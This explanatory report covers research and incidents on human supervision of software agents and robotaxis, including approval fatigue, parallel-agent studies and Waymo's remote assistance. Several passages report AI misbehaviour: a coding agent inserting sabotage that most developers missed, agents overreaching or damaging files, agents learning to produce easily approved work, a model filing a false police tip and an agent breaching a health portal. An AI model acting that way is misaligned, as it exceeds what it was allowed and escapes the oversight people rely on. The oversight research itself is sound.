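Simulator checks can reveal skill loss before an emergency does. The simulator need not always be expensive. Bainbridge thought a very simple one could teach a system's basic behaviour, although fast reactions required a realistic one. Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain mental skills. For people who supervise software agents, a copy of an old project with a known fault would be a cheap and realistic test. Simulators may still not fully replace real work, and Halldale's survey report calls simulator training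 alone insufficient for pilots.

### Proposals for users of software agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies Bainbridge's argument to software agents, claiming that overseeing them weakens the abilities that oversight requires. It adds that the agents may also get worse. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds convincing, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve.

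Critics might reply that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. According to the paper, the two differ because a search engine returns documents for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people must follow and authorise. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that the loss of skill is permanent, and the Norwegian trial gives some reason to doubt that it is.

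The position paper proposes several measures for organisations. It includes no tests of them on users of software agents, though some have support from other fields.

- **Self-monitoring training** would teach people to notice when their attention is flagging. Its prospects look modest, given that earlier research found training did not prevent automation bias. That research did not test this particular kind of training.
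- **Rotation** would move people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. Laboratory evidence supports rest breaks, but the Polish centres already alternated days with and without AI, and detection still fell. It might have fallen further without the alternation.
- **Unaided exercises** would have people regularly do the underlying task themselves. The pilot studies support this indirectly. They also suggest that developers should spend the time diagnosing faults, since mental skills appear to fade faster than routine physical ones.
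- **Matching expertise to the task** would ensure that the overseer can evaluate the output. The paper notes that even experienced developers rely too much on an agent when working in an unfamiliar programming language. A general qualification in software may therefore be too broad, and a company could instead test people with planted faults in each language or type of work.
- **Separating roles** would prevent anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. The case for this rests on incentives, and the paper offers no experiment to support it.

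Role separation would also be the hardest of these measures to apply to ordinary coding work, because the user often knows best what the agent was supposed to do and an independent reviewer would need time to learn it. The paper separately suggests that a second person review consequential actions. Separating roles only for those actions, such as changes to a live payment system, would take less of reviewers' time while covering the approvals where a conflict of interest could do the most harm.

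## Studies of people running several software agents

Most studies of people supervising several software agents at once date from 2026. They include small experiments, interviews and surveys, and Anthropic's usage logs.

### Running agents in parallel

*ParallelPilot* describes a display for running coding agents side by side. Before testing it, the researchers interviewed 14 people at their own organisation who already worked this way. Eight usually ran three agents at once, and most ran between two and four. One person had used a cloud service to give small, separate jobs to 20 agents, but the most anyone else had run was eight. On average, the interviewees spent 45% of their coding time with several agents and 49% with one.

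People mostly started another agent to fill the time they spent waiting for the first. One participant who ran five or six was nearly always answering questions or redirecting an agent, and no longer spent time waiting. Filling all the waiting time raises output, but it leaves a supervisor less time to check agents that haven't asked for help.

All 14 participants said that running agents in parallel took extra effort. They often missed errors and requests for clarification, and discovered later that an agent had been idle. One had forgotten what they had told an agent by the time they returned to it. Eleven divided the work so that agents would not interfere with each other's output. One participant found that when agents' work overlapped, reconciling it took longer than doing the tasks one at a time.

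These participants found three agents to be a workable number, but not necessarily a safe one. Half of them were doctoral interns, all had run agents in parallel at least ten times, and nobody counted the faults they let through.

### Testing a supervision display

The researchers' display shows which tasks can run at the same time and which would conflict. It also summarises what each agent has done and flags any agent that has finished, stalled or asked a question.

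Sixteen developers tried the display in a controlled experiment. Each worked for 20 minutes with the display and 20 minutes with ordinary tools, on two unfinished apps with six tickets (small, specified pieces of work) each. The researchers varied which tools came first and which app they were used on, so that neither the order nor the app would favour the display.

| Average result | Ordinary tools | With the display |
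|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The differences in the last two rows are not statistically significant, though with only 16 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest gain in control. The same participants reported a much larger gain in noticing when an agent needed them, so the display helped more with noticing than with control.

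This makes sense, because the display showed people which agent to look at but not what was wrong with its work. An agent can look busy while taking a bad approach. One participant described a tendency to "just keep going forward" and inspect the work less deeply. Others had found tracking agents by hand useful because each check reminded them what the agent was doing. When asked which setup made output easier to verify, nine people saw no difference, four chose the display and three chose ordinary tools.

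Completed tickets were also not necessarily correct. The researchers checked that each ticket had led to a matching change in the code, but they did not ask participants to review code or measure how accurately they verified it. A ticket with a hidden security hole would have counted as complete. The display could also have increased output by more than the table shows, because 14 of the 16 people finished all six tickets with it and had nothing left to do.

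### Noticing faster and reviewing properly

The fan-out formula shows why it could be a mistake for a company to raise its limit from two agents per developer to three based on these results.

In the earlier example, a coding agent runs for 12 minutes, waits 4 minutes for a review to start and needs 4 minutes of review, so a developer can handle 2.5 such agents. If a display cuts the wait to 1 minute, the developer can handle 3.4. But if a review thorough enough to find faults takes 12 minutes, the same display raises capacity only from 1.75 agents to 1.9.

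Faster alerts therefore help most when reviews are short, but reviews may be short because they are superficial. To justify a third agent, the company would need to show that its developers catch as many faults with three agents as with two, which the display experiment did not test.

A developer also cannot solve the problem by reading everything. *ParallelPilot* cites measurements in which coding agents write 34 to 47 tokens a second (a token is about three-quarters of a word), while an average adult reads about 5.3. At those rates, even one agent writing continuously produces text six to nine times faster than its supervisor can read it. Supervisors have to choose what to examine, so how well they choose matters more than how many screens they can see.

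### Finding hidden faults in one agent's work

The experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* measured those choices with a single agent. Its 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that the supplied checks caught in two, and had a fault that they missed in the other two. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

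Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. They usually did more than run the required check (65 of the 71 cases), but they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40. They produced evidence that exposed the fault in 35 cases, recognised the fault in 30, and fixed it in 26. They fixed the other two of the 28 in different ways.

In one task, an agent wrote code to add up a customer's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not. A competence standard could directly examine whether supervisors can think of tests that the code might fail.

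Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their solutions worked. In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix a hidden fault, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A supervisor's sincere sign-off may therefore be weak evidence that the work is sound.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If larger studies confirm these results, a standard should test knowledge of the work being supervised and give little credit for hours spent using agents.

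People also improved during the experiment. They fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after receiving feedback on their earlier solutions. They chose better checks and interpreted the results better, but did not check more often. The improvement may have come from the feedback or from practice, which the experiment could not separate because everyone received feedback. Either explanation suggests that training could help.

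The effect of seeing an obvious failure may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence at best.

*ParallelPilot* cites an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitoring system warned them explicitly, 56% accepted the malicious code.

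### Stakes, time and trust

One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* would not use an AI's output directly for high-value work but readily accepted it for low-stakes work. Another checked the agent's work at first, then stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found much the same. How closely practitioners scrutinized agents depended on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. When an agent asked permission to do something, they also considered whether the action fitted the task and what environment the agent was running in.

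Such adjustments work only if people judge the stakes correctly and base their trust on good evidence. Trust is more likely to go wrong, because someone who misses a hidden fault sees the task as a success and so has a reason to check less next time. Their trust can keep growing while the agent's work stays the same or gets worse.

A fair objection to the experiment is that people might catch more faults in their own company's payment system, since one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to deserve much effort. But at work they would also face larger programs, tighter deadlines and fewer clues that there was a fault to find, which could make faults harder to catch.

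### Why no single behaviour marks good oversight

*Looks Fine to Me* recorded supervisors' keystrokes, cursor movements, gaze and heart activity to look for a sign of whether they were paying attention, but did not find a reliable one.

The interviews suggest that this is because people who send an agent more messages aren't necessarily paying closer attention. Someone who gives a short instruction may not be thinking, or may know exactly what they want, and a long exchange can consist of careful questions or of repeated complaints that something doesn't work.

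In the experiment, people who fixed a hidden fault spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't fix it. The successful group was probably reading or thinking during that time. Software that tracks employees' keystrokes would have rated them as less active, and it can't distinguish reading or thinking from not working.

Time spent on a task was more informative. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the difference may be time spent fixing the fault after finding it. If managers started rewarding time spent, supervisors could raise theirs by leaving the window open longer.

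When participants rated their checking as more thorough than usual, they had generally spent longer on it and were more likely to have caught the fault. A supervisor could therefore use such ratings to notice a bad day. But one person's 4 out of 5 did not mean the same as another's, so an employer who wanted to rank staff would have to measure how many faults each person catches.

### Approval fatigue

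Approval fatigue is a gradual shift towards approving requests without reading them, after seeing many harmless ones. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is not enough to establish approval fatigue, but Anthropic tested for it directly with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command.

The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

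Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but so could differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands the testers rejected, so it is impossible to tell whether they had become less able to spot danger or just less willing to object.

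The low starting rate is more troubling than the decline. Near the beginning, these testers caught only one in six, a poor rate for a command that was meant to be obviously dangerous. Turan's simulated reviewer caught 20% of dangerous actions even when exhausted. Real developers may do better, since the testers were not protecting their own code. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing manual approval with its automated check.

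Sometimes an approval prompt gives the user too little information to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Even a rested expert could not judge that request from the prompt alone. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they don't show how often approval fails, but they suggest that prompts should describe consequences.

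Reducing the number of prompts can make oversight worse. In the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated agent. Seven of its 18 actions were overreach, meaning that the agent did more than it should have. People who decided on every action allowed 40% of the overreach. Another group first wrote rules for which kinds of action the agent could always take, could never take, or had to ask about. They saw about 11 prompts each but allowed 60% of the overreach, mostly by approving actions that their own rules had required the agent to ask about.

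This fits Turan's model, in which fewer requests help only if something sorts them by risk reasonably well. The participants' own rules did not sort them well enough. Writing the rules may also have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, though the results do not show why they approved so much.

In June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

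Salerno and colleagues warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. Someone who clicks "don't ask again" on the twentieth prompt may want the agent to have that freedom, or just want the prompts to stop. The same caution applies to employers and regulators reading approval logs, which show only that someone clicked to approve.

### Interrupting instead of approving

People who stop approving each step may still supervise an agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent).

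One interpretation is that experienced users have become careless and stopped checking the agent because it has usually been right, just as people in laboratory experiments stopped checking reliable automation. They leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and the logs contain no evidence that they looked at those turns.

Anthropic favours the other interpretation, that these users have moved from approving every step to intervening selectively. If they had stopped paying attention, they would probably interrupt less. They may also have learned when an agent is likely to go wrong. Interrupting only when it matters would be a better use of their attention than clicking through hundreds of routine prompts.

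The rise in interruptions is weaker support for this than it looks. People who approve each step can stop the agent by refusing a request. Once they turn approvals off, interrupting is the main way left to stop it, so interruptions could rise even if people were no more watchful.

The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The approval figures, which Anthropic published in February 2026, cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication must have averaged about five a day. These users may always have worked differently from people who try the product a few times.

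In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In other cases, they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic used its own model to classify the reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

A fall in the number of interventions can also look like a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this as progress, and it may well be. But if both a rise and a fall can be good signs, the number of interventions is a poor measure of the quality of supervision.

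Good supervision depends on interrupting the right turns, which the interruption rate doesn't measure. Suppose two developers each supervise 100 turns, ten of which go wrong, and each interrupts nine, a rate of 9%. If eight of the first developer's interruptions stop bad turns and just one of the second's does, only the first is supervising well.

The logs don't include this information, so they can't settle the question. Both interpretations may be true of the same person, who might react quickly when an agent gets stuck but miss a mistake that looks plausible. The results of *Looks Fine to Me* suggest this. People readily identified faults that caused a visible failure, but frequent users of agents were no better than others at finding hidden ones.

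Human involvement also seems to decline as tasks get more complex. Among actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of those in the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are thousands. Of all actions, 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that average rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day would take eight irreversible ones, and a company could reasonably reserve its supervisors' attention for those.

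### Mental fatigue among AI users

Supervising AI can be tiring even when nothing goes wrong. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, by Bedard, Kropp and colleagues in *Harvard Business Review*, describes a survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. The researchers came from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside.

According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of AI users said they had experienced mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. Some described a buzzing feeling, slower decisions and headaches. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, writes that workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload.

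Survey respondents who used up to three AI tools reported higher productivity, but reported productivity dropped sharply among those who used four or more. The survey counted tools rather than agents, so it provides no basis for a limit of three agents per person, even though the *ParallelPilot* interviewees typically ran three. A developer might supervise eight agents with one tool, while someone who uses a chatbot, a search assistant, a meeting transcriber and an image generator might supervise none.

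The survey also can't show that extra tools caused the drop. People in chaotic jobs may pick up more tools, and people who are struggling may try one after another. The fatigue question also relied on respondents to identify the cause themselves, and it did not separate ordinary use from oversight.

Self-reported productivity deserves particular caution. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down, although the developers thought they had worked faster. Newer tools may well speed people up, but people can still misjudge the effect. BCG also sells advice to companies introducing AI, so it stands to gain from the recommendation that managers redesign jobs and train staff.

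The survey is still a reason to ask supervisors about fatigue. One *ParallelPilot* interviewee independently said that following several features at once left the brain "fried quickly". Workers whose managers provided training and support reported less fatigue, though those managers may differ in other ways.

### Errors over weeks of supervision

Experiments, people's own accounts and usage logs each leave out something that a supervision ratio depends on.

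| Study | Agents per person | Period covered | Missed errors counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ParallelPilot* experiment | About 2–3 at peak | Two 20-minute blocks | No |
| *Looks Fine to Me* experiment | 1 | Six short tasks | Yes |
| Interviews and surveys | Varies | What people remember | No |
| Anthropic's usage logs | Not reported | Several months | No |

Experimenters plant faults in the outputs, so they can count the faults that people miss. But their tasks are short, whereas Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Interviews are the best source on why people do or don't check outputs, but people can't report errors they never noticed. Logs cover real work over long periods and record what people clicked, but they don't show whether those clicks were right.

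None of these studies measured how many errors a person misses over weeks of supervising a large fleet, perhaps partly because measuring this would take so long. Suppose a developer supervises ten agents that each produce 20 pieces of work a day, and 1% of the pieces contain a serious fault. After four working weeks, there would be 4,000 pieces and about 40 faults. Someone would have to review every piece again to count the faults the developer missed. That would take 800 hours at 12 minutes per piece, and the second reviewer would miss some faults too.

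Even then, if the developer had caught 20 of the 40 faults, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. Planting 40 known faults over the same four weeks would give an equally precise estimate without the 800 hours of review, as long as the planted faults were as hard to find as the real ones.

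## Operating records and incident reports

Companies that run driverless cars have logs from several years of real supervision, which the experiments lack. They publish very little of this data. Most of what the public knows comes from a US senator's letters, regulators' files and investigations of particular failures.

### Waymo's staffing

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time in February 2026, or roughly one for every 43 cars. Each assistant takes questions from whichever car sends one, so the ratio shows how many people the company keeps available, not how many cars one person can safely handle.

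Waymo has 70 remote operators on duty at one time, though KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported 70 as the total it employs. Staffing one desk for all 168 hours of the week takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so 70 desks need nearly 300 people, before allowing for holidays and illness.

Some of the 70 assistants can answer only certain kinds of requests. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo explained that its system sends each request only to an available assistant certified for that kind. About half the assistants work in the Philippines, and the hardest tasks go only to the US-based emergency team. If one kind of request suddenly becomes common, cars may have to wait while some assistants are idle.

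The published figures set an upper limit on how much help the cars receive. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo's cars gave about 400,000 rides a week at the time. That is 106 seconds of staff time per ride, including idle time and everything the emergency team does. If an answer takes 30 seconds, assistants gave at most three or four per ride on average. The true number could be far lower, since the figures are consistent with cars needing help twice a ride or once in fifty rides.

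Waymo's fleet has grown since then. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported in November on an inquiry by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Those 2,895 cars are nearly three-quarters of the fleet, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That implies a fleet of about 3,900 cars. If 70 assistants were still on duty, each would cover about 56 cars. But Waymo has published no newer staffing figure, and it told Markey that staffing would follow the number of requests and that requests per mile were falling.

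Rapid expansion could have the opposite effect, because a new city may at first need more assistants per car than an established one. Waymo served six US cities in February and 13 metropolitan areas by September (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). In California alone it gave about 357,000 rides a week in September, almost as many as the whole company gave each week in February (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reported that the cars keep meeting situations their software has no script for.

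### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies on February 3, 2026, asking 14 questions about their remote assistants. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) summarises the replies. All seven refused to disclose how often people help their vehicles.

Waymo argued that the number of requests didn't matter, because its cars send questions even when they can confidently proceed, and resolve the vast majority before anyone answers. May Mobility argued that comparisons could mislead because companies measure sessions differently. These are good reasons to define the count carefully but weaker reasons to keep it secret, since the queueing models show that nobody can work out a safe supervision ratio without the request rate. Companies could, for example, count only requests that a person answered and that changed what the vehicle did.

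Motional's letter broke down its remote sessions by type but did not give their rate. About 90% of the sessions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. The software has evidently improved at getting around obstacles, but the total number of sessions may have risen even as this share fell.

The companies disclosed more about where assistants work, how long they work, and how long a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the assistant:

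| Company | Assistants' location | One-way network delay (milliseconds) | Shifts and breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | 12-hour shifts, with lunch and other breaks |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 typical, 500 at worst | 10-minute break per 75 minutes worked, plus lunch |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 to the assistant, 80 back | Not disclosed |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | Not disclosed |
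| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed | 7.5 hours at the desk, two 15-minute breaks, plus lunch |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | Typically nine-hour shifts; assistants can log out when tired |
| Zoox | United States | 333 at worst | Regular breaks, hours not disclosed |

Markey's office objected most strongly to Waymo's overseas staff, who hold Philippine driving licences, not American ones. Waymo replied that it trains them on local road rules and tests them on each task. California accepts foreign licences for this work. Neither side offered evidence on whether the overseas assistants make more mistakes. Waymo scores its assistants on correctness, so it could help settle the argument by publishing error rates for each location.

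The office also worried about network delay. It cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledged that nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance. The delays at Waymo's American and Philippine centres differ by a tenth of a second, and a car at 25 miles an hour travels about a metre in that time. The extra metre probably matters little, because assistants take seconds to look at the scene and reply, and the car keeps checking its surroundings in the meantime.

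Waiting for a free assistant can take much longer than the signal takes to travel. When Markey asked for the average and worst-case time before a person starts to respond, Waymo replied that advice arrives on average in "a matter of seconds" and gave no worst case. Two months earlier, many of its cars had sat stopped for minutes on San Francisco streets.

Assistants' powers also differ. At Tesla, they can drive a car directly at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but had never used it outside training. Aurora allows no remote driving, and said its trucks would pull over safely if an assistant failed to respond (Aurora, 2026).

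Training ranges from a multi-day course at May Mobility, followed by tests and supervised practice, to about 60 days at Motional. Waymo requires a separate certificate for each type of request and retests everyone every six months. If an assistant makes a mistake, Waymo immediately suspends their certification until they have retrained. These arrangements seem sensible, but the letters give no pass rates or error rates to show how well they work.

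The working hours are hard to judge for the same reason. Laboratory studies support frequent breaks for people who watch for faint signals, but these assistants mostly wait for a request to appear. Still, 12 hours is a long time to stay ready, and Aurora seems to take the risk seriously, since it has a fatigue programme.

The letter from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes the most useful practice for setting a staffing ratio. Zoox tracks how busy its assistants are in real time. It can bring in more staff, shift work to another centre, or reduce the number of robotaxis available, which limits demand when it cannot add people quickly enough. The letter does not give the workload at which Zoox takes these steps.

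### Drone-delivery approvals

Zipline's approved limit of 100 aircraft per pilot leaves very little time for each drone. If every intervention takes one minute, a pilot with 100 drones in the air can give each drone one minute in every 100. With 20-minute deliveries, that allows one intervention every five flights if the pilot never pauses, or about one every seven if the pilot should be busy no more than 70% of the time.

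Even then, a change in the weather could affect all 100 drones at once. The ratio is reasonable only if the drones can land or fly home without waiting for the pilot. An approval shows that a regulator accepted such an arrangement, but a record of how pilots coped with storms would be much better evidence that it works.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco and put out traffic lights. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant first. That day many cars sent requests at about the same time, and Waymo said this "concentrated spike" delayed the responses, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

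The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) records that the cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times while they waited. One car could have stopped several times, so the number of stalled robotaxis may be lower than the 1,500-plus that some accounts reported. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car. That is about 4% of the long stops, so in nearly all the others the car eventually drove on.

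Waymo's cars also got through more than 7,000 dead traffic lights that day. If every long stop happened at a dead light, the cars made roughly four in five of those crossings without a long stop. Passengers might find that acceptable in a blackout, but hundreds of cars standing in traffic lanes were a serious problem for a city with fire engines on the move.

The assistants were probably overwhelmed because too many questions came at once, while some assistants were busy with other cities or lacked the right certificate. Stopped cars may also have blocked the cars behind them, which then needed help too. The total number of questions may have been manageable. If the cars sent one question for each of the 7,000 crossings and another for each long stop, and each answer took 30 seconds, seventy people could answer them all in a little over an hour. Waymo has not published the number of requests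 or the waiting times, so outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributed.

Phone calls to Waymo also queued. City dispatchers called 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. More assistants to answer the cars would have helped the callers only indirectly, by getting cars moving sooner. Even a prompt answer is not always enough. A deputy fire chief told the city's supervisors that remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled vehicle, and firefighters then have to do it themselves.

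Within days of the power failure, Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that Waymo planned a software update. At a hearing in March 2026, company representatives told the city's supervisors that the update was complete. They said Waymo had also revised its procedures for power cuts, trained its hotline staff further, set up a system for ranking urgent problems, and improved its ability to add staff during major incidents.

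The software update probably matters most, because a car that can handle a dead light without help doesn't send a request. But it removes only one cause of many cars requesting help at once. An earthquake could block roads, start fires and disrupt mobile networks within the same minute. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal that regulators should now require some proof that the companies could handle an earthquake.

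The staffing changes are impossible to assess. KQED reports that Waymo's representative could not say how many people the company had added for surges, and declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars or say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that in January the company had refused to say how many cars had stalled.

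Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. The 53-minute wait was more than 100 times that limit. A separate telephone team could meet this rule while cars still waited for assistants, so a standard for demand surges would need a maximum wait for each queue.

### The Austin school bus

The blackout delayed answers. In Austin, Texas, an assistant gave a quick answer that was wrong.

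According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent an assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus.

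Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car did. The NTSB has not explained the assistant's mistake. The assistant may have seen other cars driving past and concluded that the bus was not loading, or the image may have been unclear or outdated. Haste could also have caused the mistake, since Waymo measures its assistants on handling time as well as correctness.

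All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. His office argued, rightly, that this case casts doubt on that assurance. The car had stopped correctly and moved off only after a person wrongly answered that there was no reason to wait. Software can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist in the way, but rejecting a person's answer is much harder when the software requested it because its own assessment was uncertain.

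The office also asked whether the assistant had a US driving licence. The NTSB placed the assistant in Novi, Michigan, so this case doesn't support the objection about overseas staff. A licence requirement would probably not have prevented the error. Drivers learn to stop for a school bus, but the assistant had to recognise a bus's signals on a screen. Testing assistants on recorded scenes, including confusing ones in which other cars drive past the bus, would be more relevant.

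The design of the question also matters, because a wrong "No" sent an empty car past children, while a wrong "Yes" would have kept it waiting for about a minute. Waymo could require two assistants to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If each wrongly answered "No" once in 100 times, and their errors were independent, both would do so once in 10,000. Two people looking at the same poor image would both be wrong more often than that, but a second opinion on this one kind of question would still take little extra work.

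The findings so far are preliminary, and Koopman expects a final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). Meanwhile, the NTSB has looked into further incidents in Austin, including one on March 25 (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, 2026).

The school-bus problem seems to lie mostly in the driving software. Waymo issued a software recall for 3,067 cars in December 2025. According to Reuters, NHTSA opened its new inquiry because most of the incidents happened after the date by which Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, although a car can illegally pass a bus without being cited.

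Assistants can also do useful work that gets far less attention. In another case that the NTSB is investigating, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, braked but hit a student, causing minor injuries. An assistant in Novi called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. No assistant could have prevented the collision, because the car's own software has to handle anything that happens within a second or two.

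### The Tempe crash

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when necessary. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the operator had been looking at her phone and had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

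The Uber operator was in the car rather than supervising remotely, but the case is evidence that a low ratio of vehicles to supervisors is not enough to make supervision safe. She had one car, a direct view of the road and a brake pedal, and could have stopped the car if she had been watching. Uber had earlier reduced the crew from two people to one, and its managers rarely reviewed the recordings that would have shown whether operators were paying attention. The NTSB blamed the company's poor oversight as well as the operator's distraction, and criticised Uber for failing to guard against automation complacency.

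### Late detection and late disclosure

Many people will see a car stopped in a junction, but there may be no witnesses when a software agent does something wrong on a website. In two cases from 2026, the organisations affected did not find out for months.

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's AI models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed the incident in October, among other cases, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The tip was marked as spam and apparently did little harm. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", a response covered in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and a report in The Business Times.

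In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Both delays include the time the company took to notice the breach and the time it then took to tell anyone outside, so they give only an upper limit on detection time of about two months in the first case and three in the second. The distinction between detection and disclosure matters for a competence standard. Suppose two companies each take 60 days to disclose a breach. One notices after a day and spends the other 59 deciding what to say, while the other notices after 59 days and calls the victim the next morning. Better-trained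 supervisors, or fewer agents per supervisor, might help the second company, but the first needs a deadline for disclosure.

Late disclosure can also make the harm worse, because the affected organisation is often best placed to limit it. The police can discard a false tip before a detective acts on it, and a health agency can check which records an agent opened, but only once they know about the incident.

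Incident reports should give at least four times: when the agent acted, when the company's systems first recorded a sign of trouble, when a person recognised the trouble, and when the company told those affected. A long gap between the agent's action and the first recorded sign suggests poor monitoring tools. A gap between that sign and a person recognising the trouble suggests that supervisors had too many alerts or did not understand them.

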